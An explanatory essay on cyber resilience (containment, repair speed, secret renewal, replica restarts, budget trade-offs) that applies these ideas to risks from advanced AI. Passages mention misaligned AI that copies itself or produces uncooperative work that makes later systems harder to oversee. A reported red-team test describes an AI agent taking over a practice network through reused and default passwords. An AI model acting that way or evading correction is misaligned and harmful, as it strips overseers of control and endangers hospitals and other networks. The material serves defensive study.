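# Resilience and recovery as an alternative to complete defensive coverage

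## Accepting breaches, limiting them and repairing the damage

In computer security, resilience is the ability to keep working under attack, recover afterwards and adapt before the next attack. Engineers contrast it with complete coverage, which aims to protect every system well enough to prevent all breaches. A breach occurs when an attacker gains unauthorised access to a system or control over it. Defenders who rely on resilience still try to keep intruders out, but they expect some to get in. They therefore spend much of their budget on limiting each intrusion, keeping essential services running during it and repairing the damage.

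Governments now recommend this approach to operators of power grids, water supplies and hospitals, and AI policy researchers have proposed it for the risks of advanced AI. It is weakest against damage that nobody can repair. This is a particular concern with misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, because some of what such a system might gain could be permanent.

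For example, a clerk in a hospital's billing office receives an email that seems to come from the IT department, follows the link and types a password into a fake login page. That evening a stranger logs in to the hospital's network under the clerk's name. No software has failed, and in the network's logs the intrusion looks like the clerk working late.

### Why complete coverage is hard

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 staff accounts, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being breached in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none is breached is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the hospital has an 86% chance of at least one breach a year. In general, with *n* accounts and a yearly risk *p* for each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Halving the risk of every account lowers the hospital's chance of a breach only to 63%. Lowering it to 10% would require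 cutting each account's risk to about a nineteenth of its original level.

The numbers are invented, and real failures are not independent. If 400 machines share a flaw, one attack can compromise them all. This correlation makes a year without any breach somewhat more likely than the formula implies, but it also makes a breach much larger when one occurs.

The formula also leaves out the attacker's initiative, which is the choice of when, where and how to strike. The hospital has to protect all 2,000 accounts every night of the year, while the attacker needs only one and can wait for the holiday weekend when two people staff the IT desk. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases its advice on this kind of opponent, known as an advanced persistent threat. Such an opponent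 has skill and money, pursues its goals over a long period, adapts to what the defenders do, and can take advantage of other strains on a system, such as a natural disaster.

The traditional defence was a strong perimeter, a guarded boundary with trusted machines inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also from NIST, gives two reasons why this no longer suffices. An organisation with remote offices, home workers and cloud services has no single boundary to guard, and attackers who cross a boundary can then move around inside unhindered. The hospital has both problems. Radiologists read scans from home, an outside laboratory sends in results, and the stranger with the clerk's password is already inside the network.

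### After the password works

The billing account gives access to little beyond billing records, so the intruder tries to spread from there to other systems, which security engineers call lateral movement. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, describes one common route. Intruders such as those behind Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, steal login details from the directory that manages a network's accounts. If office computers share accounts with the machines that run physical equipment, the intruders can use those details to reach the machines. In a hospital, the same route could lead from billing to the ventilation or the drug cabinets.

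Containment means stopping a breach from spreading beyond the systems first taken. Defenders usually do this through segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. If a hospital has segmented its network well, an intruder who breaks into the billing system stays there, and the breach causes only minor disruption.

If an intruder reaches a hospital's patient records and staff have to switch them off, the hospital can limit the disruption through graceful degradation, which means losing functions in a planned order so that the essential ones continue. It postpones routine operations first and outpatient clinics next, while the emergency department carries on with paper charts. Without a plan, the order in which functions fail depends on how the systems are connected, and the emergency department may fail early.

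The hospital then needs two kinds of repair. Restoration returns data and systems to a known good state, usually from backups. Eviction removes the intruder and every means it has of returning. Changing the clerk's password does not evict an intruder that has meanwhile created a second account or left a program on a forgotten server. The ability to survive a clean-up is called persistence, and a hospital that restores its records without ending it may lose them again the following week. Ross and colleagues note that an intruder can go unnoticed for months or years, and in the worst case forever. They also warn that the intruder may use the confusion of recovery to set up a new foothold, and that staff must judge how far to trust each system as it comes back.

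### Where the idea stands in official practice

Ross and colleagues organise resilience around four goals. *Anticipate* means staying prepared, with contingency plans and current knowledge of the threats. *Withstand* means continuing essential functions during a disruption. This does not require detecting the attack, since staff may mistake an intruder's activity for user error and still keep the service running. *Recover* means restoring functions during and after the disruption, in stages if necessary. *Adapt* means changing the organisation's functions, or what supports them, as technology and threats change.

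The more specific objectives under these goals include "constrain", which means limiting damage, and "reconstitute", which means restoring as much function as possible. Another is "prevent or avoid", which is described as feasible under restricted circumstances. Ross and colleagues compare a resilient system to the human body, which has an immune system and can repair itself, yet cannot fend off every hazard and does not always return to its earlier health. They write that all discussions of resilience rest "on the assumption that the adversary will breach defenses" and stay for a long time.

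As a design rule, this assumption is called "assume breach". It is central to zero trust, the approach that Rose and colleagues set out. Designers who follow it treat the organisation's own network as no more trustworthy than any other, check every access request afresh, and give each user only the access their work requires. In the hospital, a login under the clerk's name is therefore not trusted just because it comes from inside the building, and it gives access only to the billing system. The rule does little to stop the theft of the password, but it limits what a thief can do with it. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, pairs "assume breach" with "never trust, always verify" and traces the US government's zero trust strategies to a presidential order.

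In May 2026 CISA extended this thinking to wartime with its CI Fortify initiative. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the guidance follows Australian advice from 2025 and comes amid warnings that China might sabotage Western infrastructure to deter interference in an invasion of Taiwan. CISA advises operators to disconnect their vital systems from other networks, keep running in isolation, and quickly recover whatever an attacker compromises. The American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed the guidance as timely for hospitals. The recommended preparations include backing up critical files and practising the switch to manual working.

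The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners published instructions in July for building isolation points, where an operator can cut one part of a network off from another. They expect these to contain attacks and shorten the time needed to evict an intruder and restore full service. They also warn that isolation forces staff to fall back on manual processes, causes isolated systems to miss security updates, and leads people to transfer data on removable media, which may carry infections.

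### From networks to advanced AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for work on resilience to AI. It defines adaptation as adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm from AI, while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how widely they spread. This excludes measures that change the capabilities themselves or restrict access to them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

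The argument for adaptation resembles the argument against relying on a perimeter. Restrictions work when few organisations can build a powerful system, but that number grows as costs fall. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail, since some developers leave them out and users with a copy of the model can often remove them cheaply.

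Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain that runs from development and diffusion through use and initial harm to wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three links. Suppose a criminal used an AI system to write the email that fooled the billing clerk. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff names and addresses off public pages. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, by training staff to spot such emails. Remedy, which includes containment, backups and paper charts, reduces the harm once the criminal is in. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly than the engineers do, to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results.

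The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, sorts resilience measures into resistance, absorption, recovery and adaptation. The last three correspond closely to NIST goals. Resistance differs from the remaining NIST goal, anticipation, because it reduces the likelihood or severity of a shock, while anticipation means being ready for one.

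| Stage | Goal in Ross and colleagues | Category in Bengio and colleagues | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Anticipate | Resist | A second proof of identity at login; a rehearsed plan |
| During | Withstand | Absorb | A segmented network; paper charts in the emergency department |
| After | Recover | Recover | Rebuilding from offline backups without paying a ransom |
| Later | Adapt | Adapt | Reporting the incident; new rules for accounts |

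Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-related harm. Their examples come from older, non-AI risks. One shows how services depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. A hospital that restores its own systems faces much the same problem if its outside laboratory is still down.

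Expert opinion has nonetheless moved towards resilience. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, made societal resilience a fourth main area alongside risk assessment, development and control. Its stated reason was that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

### The argument in four premises

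An irreversible gain here is something an attacker takes or destroys that the defender cannot recover or rebuild in time to matter.

1. Some breaches will succeed.
2. A breach that the defender contains and repairs costs only a limited, temporary loss.
3. So the attacker's initiative matters mainly where its gains are irreversible.
4. So prevention should concentrate there.

If an intruder scrambles a hospital's appointment calendar over a holiday weekend and staff restore it by Tuesday, the intruder gains very little from the timing. But backups can't make the psychiatric notes of 5,000 patients secret again once an intruder has copied them, so one successful theft on any night of the year is enough to expose them.

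Premise 1 has the most support. The best hope of escaping it is AI that finds and fixes flaws before attackers can use them. Bernardi and colleagues raise that possibility, and the Singapore Consensus reports that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. Whether that favours defenders depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owners install the fix. Fixing software flaws also would not address cases like the clerk's password. The section on how fast repair must be assumes that breaches happen and uses a steady-state model to calculate the share of systems an attacker holds at any one time.

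The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, and each condition in it can fail. The section on stopping a breach from spreading examines whether a breach can be "contained", and the sections on restoring from backups and removing an intruder examine whether the damage can be "repaired". Whether losses are "limited" and "temporary" depends partly on repair speed, since they become continuous if an attacker breaks in faster than the hospital recovers. It also depends on what happens to people in the meantime. The hospital may restore its records intact while a patient whose operation it postponed does not recover. The section on essential services covers this kind of harm.

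A later section sets out a test for which gains are irreversible, a question that follows from premise 3, and two more apply it to AI systems that have copied themselves and to other gains that could be permanent. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that some harms may become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That works only while the agencies still have the power to do it.

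Premise 4 depends on the defender knowing in advance where the irreversible gains lie. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky stressed the limits of such foresight when he compared anticipation with resilience. The attacker's target also matters, since good backups of the calendar are of little use against an intruder who heads straight for the psychiatric notes. The section on whether attackers would aim for the irreversible first discusses that possibility.

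## How fast repair must be to keep up with attack

Whether a breach stays a limited and temporary loss depends partly on how long it lasts. Reliability engineers face the same question with machines that break down by accident. Their basic measure is availability, the fraction of time a system is up and able to do its job:

availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair)

A records server that runs for an average of 99 days between breakdowns and takes an average of one day to fix is available 99% of the time. When repairs are short compared with the gaps between failures, the fraction of time lost is close to the average repair time divided by the average time to failure. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) point out that cutting repair time tenfold improves availability as much as making failures ten times rarer.

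In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), David Patterson and colleagues had already proposed a research programme focused on repair time, treating hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". Operator error was the leading cause of outages in their data on internet sites, and better hardware would not prevent it. Candea and colleagues added that repair time is easy to measure, whereas measuring how rarely good hardware fails takes many years of operation. Their technique restarts the smallest component that seems to be at fault, then progressively larger parts if that does not help. It suits accidental faults, most of which are transient and disappear on a restart, but it does not stop an intruder who got in with a stolen password from using it again.

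### The share of systems an attacker holds

Suppose an attacker breaches each clean system at an average rate of *a* per day, and the defender repairs each compromised system at a rate of *r* per day. Repair here means ending the attacker's control, and its average duration, 1/*r* days, includes the time before anyone notices the breach. Let *x* be the share of systems that are compromised. The attacker gains *a*(1 − *x*) a day and the defender wins back *rx*. The share settles where the two are equal:

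*a*(1 − *x*) = *rx*, so *x* = *a*/(*a* + *r*)

This is one minus availability, with 1/*a* as the time to failure and 1/*r* as the time to repair.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.5. The attacker breaches each clean system about once in 100 days, repair takes two days, and about 2% of systems are compromised at any time. If attack becomes fifty times faster, the share rises to 50%. If repair then becomes fifty times faster as well, the share returns to 2%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

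Repairing fifty times faster means taking 58 minutes instead of two days to notice the intruder, decide what to do and rebuild the machine. According to Armando Fox's project page, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, 99.999% availability allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which is out of reach if people must take part in every operational decision. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, propose AI agents that detect and respond to routine attacks on their own and pass ambiguous or high-impact cases to human operators. This reduces the average repair time only if few cases wait for a person or the waits are short.

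The average is also sensitive to undetected intruders. Suppose the defender repairs 99% of breaches in 58 minutes, but the other 1% stay hidden for 200 days. The average repair time is then just over two days, and with the faster attack the compromised share is back at 50%. Ross and colleagues warn that intruders can go unnoticed for months or years, so a defender who measures repair times only for the breaches it detects will overestimate *r*.

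The model treats every system as separate. It leaves out the queues that form when repair teams are scarce and the way an intruder can use one compromised system to reach the next. Later sections cover both.

### Harm that repair cannot undo

So far every loss ends when the repair does. Now suppose that some breaches also cause irreversible harm, in one of two ways.

Harm may build up the longer an intruder stays in the hospital's network, because a longer search is more likely to find something the hospital cannot get back. Suppose each compromised system has a one-in-a-million chance per day of leading to such a loss. In the original case, about 20 systems are compromised at any time, which makes roughly 7,200 system-days a year and a 0.7% yearly chance of at least one loss. With 500 systems compromised, the yearly chance is 17%, and it falls back to 0.7% when repair catches up.

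Harm may instead occur at the moment of entry, for example when a program copies a file of passwords as soon as it runs. If each breach has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm, however long it lasts, the total risk depends only on the number of breaches.

| Case | Systems compromised | Breaches a year | Yearly chance, harm builds with time | Yearly chance, harm at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
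| Original rates | 2% | about 3,600 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Attack 50 times faster | 50% | about 91,000 | 17% | 9% |
| Repair 50 times faster too | 2% | about 179,000 | 0.7% | 16% |

In the middle case, faster repair nearly doubles the chance of harm at the moment of entry, because the attacker already holds half the systems and can breach them again only after they are repaired. Fast repair shortens each stay but does not prevent entry, so the defender can lower this risk only by making breaches rarer or by ensuring that a newly breached system gives access to nothing irreplaceable.

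Candea and colleagues cite research on ordinary outages in which users judged websites with frequent short failures to be more available than sites with rare long ones, even when total downtime was the same. But when an attack does its harm at entry, rare long failures should be preferable to frequent short ones.

Most real harm falls between these two cases. Suppose an intruder needs a full day to copy the psychiatric notes, and repair is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If repair takes two days on average, 61% of intruders finish before it arrives. If it takes 58 minutes on average, practically none do. But if automated intruders can find and copy the notes in five minutes, 92% succeed even when repair averages 58 minutes. Faster attackers can therefore do harm almost as soon as they get in, even where it would otherwise build with time.

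### When repair depends on systems the attacker can take

The hospital repairs its machines with other machines. Technicians need their laptops, the directory of accounts, the backup server and some way to talk to each other, and an intruder can take any of these. A simple way to model this is to let the repair rate shrink with the share of systems still clean, from *r* to *r*(1 − *x*). The balance becomes

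*a*(1 − *x*) = *r*(1 − *x*)*x*, so *x* = *a*/*r*

At the original rates, this dependence makes almost no difference, since 0.01/0.5 is still 2%. The difference grows as attacks speed up. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.25, the compromised share is 33% if repair is independent and 50% if it is not. At *a* = 0.45, the shares are 47% and 90%. When *a* equals *r*, independent repair still keeps half the systems uncompromised, but a defender whose repair depends on those systems eventually loses them all.

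Recovery is also harder when repair depends on clean systems. If the attack drops to its original rate when only one system in 1,000 is still clean, independent repair brings the clean share to 49% in under a day and a half. Dependent repair takes about two weeks, because the few clean systems must first repair enough others to speed up the work. If no clean system is left, dependent repair cannot restart, since any repair rate multiplied by zero is zero. Buying faster tools therefore helps only before the last clean system is lost.

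A small reserve that the attacker cannot reach changes this. When *a* and *r* are both 0.5, the defender loses everything without such a reserve. Adding an isolated repair team that works at a tenth of the normal speed keeps 27% of the defender's systems clean and lets it recover even from a total loss. This is a quantitative reason for keeping backups and repair tools offline, as CISA's advice on isolation implies.

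Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a model of AI development with a similar feedback loop. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work, where uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Developers rely on AI help to find and fix uncooperative behaviour, so if they fall behind, they lose the tools they were using to keep up. Under the central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% they treat as high risk. Getting just under 10% would take either halving the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems or making detection and repair three to six times more effective. By that estimate, preventing new cases is more efficient.

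The estimates are rough. The researchers calibrated the model as if all AI misbehaviour reproduced itself in later systems, which they acknowledge is not true today, and they warn that uncertainty in several parameters can reverse the prediction.

### A contest for control that neither side can see

The rate model fixes how often each side acts, but real attackers and defenders choose when to act, without knowing who is in control. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time, and a move always gives the mover control. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player can learn who held the resource only by moving. Each move carries a penalty, measured in time in control. A player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the penalties averaged over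 time.

In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. The defender moves at rate *d* and the attacker at a slower rate *a*. The chance that the attacker moves between two consecutive defender moves is *a*/*d*. An attacker who does so moves, on average, halfway through the interval and holds the resource for the remaining half. The attacker therefore has control for a fraction *a*/(2*d*) of the time. If the hospital resets a system every two days and an attacker strikes every 100 days, that is 1%. If both sides moved at random moments, the share would be *a*/(*a* + *d*), the formula from the rate model, or about 2%. Regular resets do better because they leave no unusually long gaps.

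The most useful result is that a defender can reset a resource often enough to make attacking it unprofitable. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as *k* days of control are worth. The attacker can expect to hold the resource for at most half of each interval between resets, so if the defender resets more often than once every 2*k* days, each attack costs more than it gains and the attacker's best strategy is not to play. If a break-in costs as much as one day of control is worth, resetting a little more often than every two days is enough. If automation makes break-ins fifty times cheaper, the defender has to reset about every 58 minutes to get the same effect, and each reset must also become fifty times cheaper to keep total spending the same. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise designers to make resets cheap, for instance by running servers as virtual machines that staff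 can rebuild from a clean image.

Resetting on a regular schedule fails against an attacker who learns the schedule, because they can attack just after each reset and keep control most of the time. The defender can counter this by resetting at unpredictable intervals, or so often that control for a whole interval is not worth the effort of an attack.

The assumption likely to fail first is that a move always retakes control. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a variant in which reinstalling a machine's software removes an attacker who used a previously unknown flaw, but patching the machine does not. A hospital that resets its billing system every hour can still fail to evict an intruder who has a hidden second account on another server.

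The scoring is also a limitation because it rewards time in control, and so describes attackers who want to stay. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish these from attackers on a one-time mission. Someone who wants only to copy the psychiatric notes needs control only once, so frequent resets will not make the attempt unprofitable unless the copying is slow.

The game also has only one resource, and no player can hold part of it. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources, since attackers rarely face a system with only one thing to take. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game but keeps the single indivisible resource.

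### Sharing a secret among machines that will all fall

Resetting a password makes the stolen copy useless, but the hospital cannot reset its patients' medical histories, and some cryptographic keys are nearly as hard to replace. Cryptographers asked whether a group of machines could keep such secrets for years even if an attacker eventually broke into every one of them.

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models an attacker that moves between machines in a network. In each round, the attacker can control a fixed fraction of the machines, read everything in their memory and make them misbehave in any way. It can then move to others, and over time it may visit them all. When it leaves a machine, or the defender detects it there, the machine restarts from memory that nobody can rewrite. Ostrovsky and Yung prove that if the fraction is small enough, the network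 can keep a database secret and correct indefinitely. They also assume that infection spreads no faster than recovery, because otherwise the attacker ends up controlling the whole system, which they call a "hopeless case".

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) adapted the idea for practical use. It builds on a standard way of splitting a secret. For example, the number 7 can be split among three servers, so that any two can recover it, by using a random line that equals 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3*x*. Each server gets one of the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two servers can work out the 7 because two points fix a line. One server alone can't, because a line through one point can take any value at zero. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a large prime, and curves instead of lines when more than two servers must cooperate.

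At the start of each period, such as a week, the servers together choose a new random line that passes through zero, such as 5*x*, and add its values to their shares. The shares become 15, 23 and 31, and the secret is still 7. An attacker who stole the 10 from the first server last week and steals the 23 from the second this week computes −3 instead of 7. The attacker must therefore capture enough servers within a single period. Herzberg and colleagues note that for a secret that has to last five years, weekly renewal reduces the time the attacker has to do this from five years to one week.

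Suppose a secret is shared among five servers, any three of which can recover it, and each server has an independent 1% chance of being breached in any week. Over five years, the chance that an attacker collects three usable shares is above 99% if the shares are never renewed and about 0.3% if they are renewed weekly.

Speeding up renewal as much as attack does not restore that figure. If attacks come fifty times faster and the servers renew their shares fifty times as often, the risk in each period stays the same, but there are fifty times as many periods. The five-year risk rises to about 12%, because losing the secret in any one period is permanent. Keeping the risk at 0.3% would require renewing the shares about 350 times as often, or roughly every half hour.

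The scheme works only if an attacker compromises fewer than half the servers in any period, honest servers erase their old shares, a restart removes the intruder, and all servers follow a common clock. The clock is the easiest to attack, because an attacker can delay messages by flooding the network, without breaking into anything. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, does not need synchronised timing and so tolerates some of these attacks. Changing the timing does not help if one flaw lets an attacker into three servers on the same afternoon.

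### Restarting machines before anyone suspects them

Secret sharing keeps information confidential, but a hospital also needs its records system to keep giving correct answers while an intruder controls some of the machines running it. Engineers call a failure Byzantine if the failed machine may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false information to the others. The standard protection is to run the service on several machines, called replicas. With 3*f* + 1 replicas, the service can tolerate *f* such failures, so four replicas tolerate one. A user accepts an answer once *f* + 1 replicas agree on it, because at least one of them must be working correctly.

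Earlier designs kept this guarantee only if fewer than a third of the replicas failed over the entire life of the system, so a patient attacker could compromise them one at a time. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, removed that weakness by restarting every replica on a timer, even those no one suspects, because a compromised replica may behave correctly until the attacker needs it. They staggered the restarts so that the other replicas keep the service running. After a restart, the replica compares its data with the others' and fetches whatever is missing or corrupt. The replicas also change their cryptographic keys often, which stops an attacker from impersonating a machine it used to control.

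With these measures the system can survive any number of failures over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas fail within a "window of vulnerability". The window is roughly the time between restarts plus twice the time between key changes. Castro and Liskov tested a file service on four machines, simulating the restarts and the special hardware in software. With a small set of files, a full recovery took 43 seconds, including 30 for the restart. Restarting every three and a half minutes gave a window of four minutes and slowed the service by 16%. With a larger set, the window had to be 10.5 minutes, but the service slowed by only 2%. Assuming a one-second restart, they reduced the window to 1.5 minutes, which slowed the service by 27%.

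The first assumption to fail is that the replicas are compromised independently. Suppose each of the four has a 1% chance of being compromised in some window. If these events are independent, the chance that two or more are compromised, which defeats the system, is about 0.06%. If all four run the same software and are compromised through the same flaw, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single machine, so the extra machines add no protection. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their method is not useful when failures are strongly correlated. They suggest running different operating systems and different versions of the service under different administrators, which costs far more than running four copies of one system.

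Other conditions are easier to meet. Each machine needs a secure chip for its private key, a small program that an intruder cannot rewrite and a timer that an intruder cannot stop without touching the machine. Flooding the network can lengthen the window, but the replicas can time each recovery and alert an administrator when one takes too long. A limit that is harder to overcome, described by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, is that the guarantee holds only while recoveries outpace the maximum failure rate that the designers assumed at installation. They propose letting the sound replicas also force a restart of any replica they detect or suspect to be compromised. An attacker who becomes fifty times faster after installation can still exceed the assumed rate.

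The method also does not keep data secret. Every replica holds a full copy, so an intruder who controls one of the hospital's four machines for a minute may read patient records, and restarting the machine cannot make those records secret again.

### Dividing a budget between prevention and recovery

Faster repair and fewer breaches both cost money, and several recent papers have modelled how to split the spending. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, give a defender one budget for both. If the defender spends *P* on protecting a machine and the attacker spends *Y* on attacking it, the attack succeeds with probability *Y*/(*Y* + *P*). Money kept for recovery shortens the time the machine stays compromised, with diminishing returns and a minimum of one unit of time. The defender tries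 to minimise the expected time that machines stay compromised, weighted by the value of each machine.

Suppose a defender has one machine and a budget of 10, the attacker also spends 10, and recovery takes 1 + 10/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the amount spent on recovery. The expected cost is 1.91 if the defender spends everything on recovery and 5.5 if everything goes to prevention. The best split puts about 3.4 into prevention and the rest into recovery, for an expected cost of 1.73. If the attacker spends fifty times as much, prevention hardly lowers the chance of a breach, so the whole budget should go to recovery.

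That conclusion depends on counting only time. Suppose each breach also causes a fixed loss of 10 that repair cannot reduce. Against the original attacker, the best split puts about three quarters of the budget into prevention, up from a third. This illustrates premise 4 of the argument for resilience.

Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues mainly studied detection. Their defender's alarms miss some compromised machines and go off for some clean ones. They conclude that better alarms should shift money towards prevention. A defender who knows which machines to clean wastes less on cleaning the others and can spend the savings on keeping intruders out. Their proof covers only what happens when an alarm sounds, so the better evidence is their numerical solutions, which show the same pattern for a total budget of 10. They also find that alarms help most against weak attackers, since knowing which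 machines are compromised is of little use when nearly all of them are.

The trade-off may be less severe for a network of hospitals. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) measures harm as delayed treatment and unmet demand for care, and scores a defence on total loss, resistance to the attack and recovery. Plans that improve resistance worsen recovery, and vice versa, but the total loss barely changes. Hospitals might therefore have some freedom to choose between the two without treating fewer patients. The result comes from a limited set of computations, and the modellers call for a more comprehensive study.

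*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, gives the general form of these models. A defender spends *x* on defence and *y* on recovery, which leaves it with an amount *M*, and *U* describes its attitude to risk:

expected utility = (1 − *p*(*x*)) · *U*(*M*) + *p*(*x*) · *U*(*M* − *L*(*y*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of a breach and *L*(*y*) is the loss that remains after recovery. According to the review, the best split reflects assumptions about these functions, not measurements, and modellers should show how the answer changes with those assumptions. The assumption about *L* matters most for irreversible harm, such as the theft of the psychiatric notes, where *L* hardly falls however much the hospital spends on recovery.

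## Stopping a breach from spreading

Intruders use one machine to reach the next, so the size of a breach depends on how far they spread before something stops them. The rate model left this out. Some measures, such as segmentation, limit what an intruder can reach no matter how fast the intruder moves. Others, such as isolating a suspect machine, can start only after detection and have to take effect before the intruder moves on.

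### From the clerk's password to the directory

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents spreading through a Windows office network, breaks lateral movement into discovery, gaining access, acquiring credentials, raising privileges and checking that each step worked. In the hospital, the intruder who logs in as the billing clerk first looks for other machines that the clerk's computer can contact, then searches the clerk's computer for login details. Suppose a technician once logged in there to fix a printer, and the computer kept a copy of the technician's credentials. The intruder uses them to log in to the next machine as an administrator and repeats the process. Eventually it may find the credentials of someone who manages the directory of accounts. With control of the directory, the intruder can copy everyone's password data, create accounts and open any system that relies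 on the directory.

An attacker can spread through a network without exploiting a software flaw. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an AI attacker, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against practice networks used for security exercises. One network imitated a company with about 20 machines in seven segments. In the better of two attempts, the attacker took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in just over four hours. It entered the outer firewall with login details from a configuration file, moved through the inner firewall, and reached the company's security monitoring system, which still had its factory password. From there it got into the directory and copied the password data of all 22 users. Every step relied on default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools.

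Each of the usual barriers interrupts a particular step.

| What the intruder does | Barrier | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for other machines | Segmentation | Billing computers can contact the billing server and email, and nothing else |
| Uses the stolen account's own permissions | Least privilege | The clerk's account opens only billing records |
| Collects administrators' credentials | Separate administrator accounts | Staff who manage the directory never use those accounts on office computers |
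| Sends commands to physical equipment | One-way link | Ventilation sensors send readings out, but no data can travel in |
| Moves on from a machine it controls | Automatic isolation | Software disconnects a computer that starts probing its neighbours |

Least privilege, the zero trust rule of minimal access, is hardest to apply to administrators because their work requires so much access. Using separate accounts for administrative work reduces the danger by keeping powerful credentials off the machines an intruder is likely to take first. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reported that Microsoft recommends this kind of tiered administration. The company described the core failure that attack testers have exploited for years as "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Standing access is permission that an account holds even when no one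 is using it.

A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, so it blocks traffic the other way even when an intruder has valid credentials. Most other barriers fail in that case. For example, a firewall that admits anyone with a valid login no longer separates two segments once an intruder controls the directory that issues logins. CISA's warning about office computers and physical equipment sharing accounts therefore matters even in a well-segmented network.

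### When an intrusion dies out

Epidemiologists measure how many new infections each infected person causes on average. If the number is below one, the outbreak shrinks and ends. Similarly, a breach dies out if each compromised machine leads to the compromise of fewer than one other machine on average.

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 machines, of which 400 share a flaw. A self-spreading program on each infected machine attacks 10 randomly chosen machines an hour, and staff isolate the infected machine after two hours. One attack in five hits a machine with the flaw, so early in the outbreak:

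new infections per infected machine = 10 attacks an hour × 2 hours × 0.2 = 4

If each infected machine initially infects an average of four others, an outbreak will reach about 98% of the vulnerable machines unless it dies out by chance at the start. If segmentation blocks four out of five connections, that average falls to 0.8, and an outbreak that begins with one machine reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, machines, including the first, before it ends.

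If the program then becomes fifty times faster, each infected machine causes up to 40 new infections despite the segmentation. To bring that number back below one, staff would have to isolate each infected machine within three minutes, or segmentation would have to block more than 99% of connections.

A capable intruder, however, skips blocked connections, takes over the machines it can reach, and searches for a way out. For this kind of attack, it makes more sense to count segments. Suppose the 400 machines are divided into 20 segments of 20, and the intruder takes a whole segment before anyone reacts. If each machine has a 2% chance of offering a route into another segment, such as a stored administrator password, each lost segment leads to 0.4 others. The breach then ends after fewer than two segments on average. At 6%, each lost segment leads to 1.2 others, and the breach can spread through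 much of the hospital. Halving the size of the segments lowers the 1.2 to 0.6.

A faster intruder finds the remaining routes sooner but cannot use routes the defender has removed. Removing routes is therefore more reliable than reacting quickly, provided the defender knows where the routes are.

### What it took to stop a worm

Early research on containment concerned worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In their 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated similar worms to find out how fast and how widespread a defence would have to be. They counted a worm as contained if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, it infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

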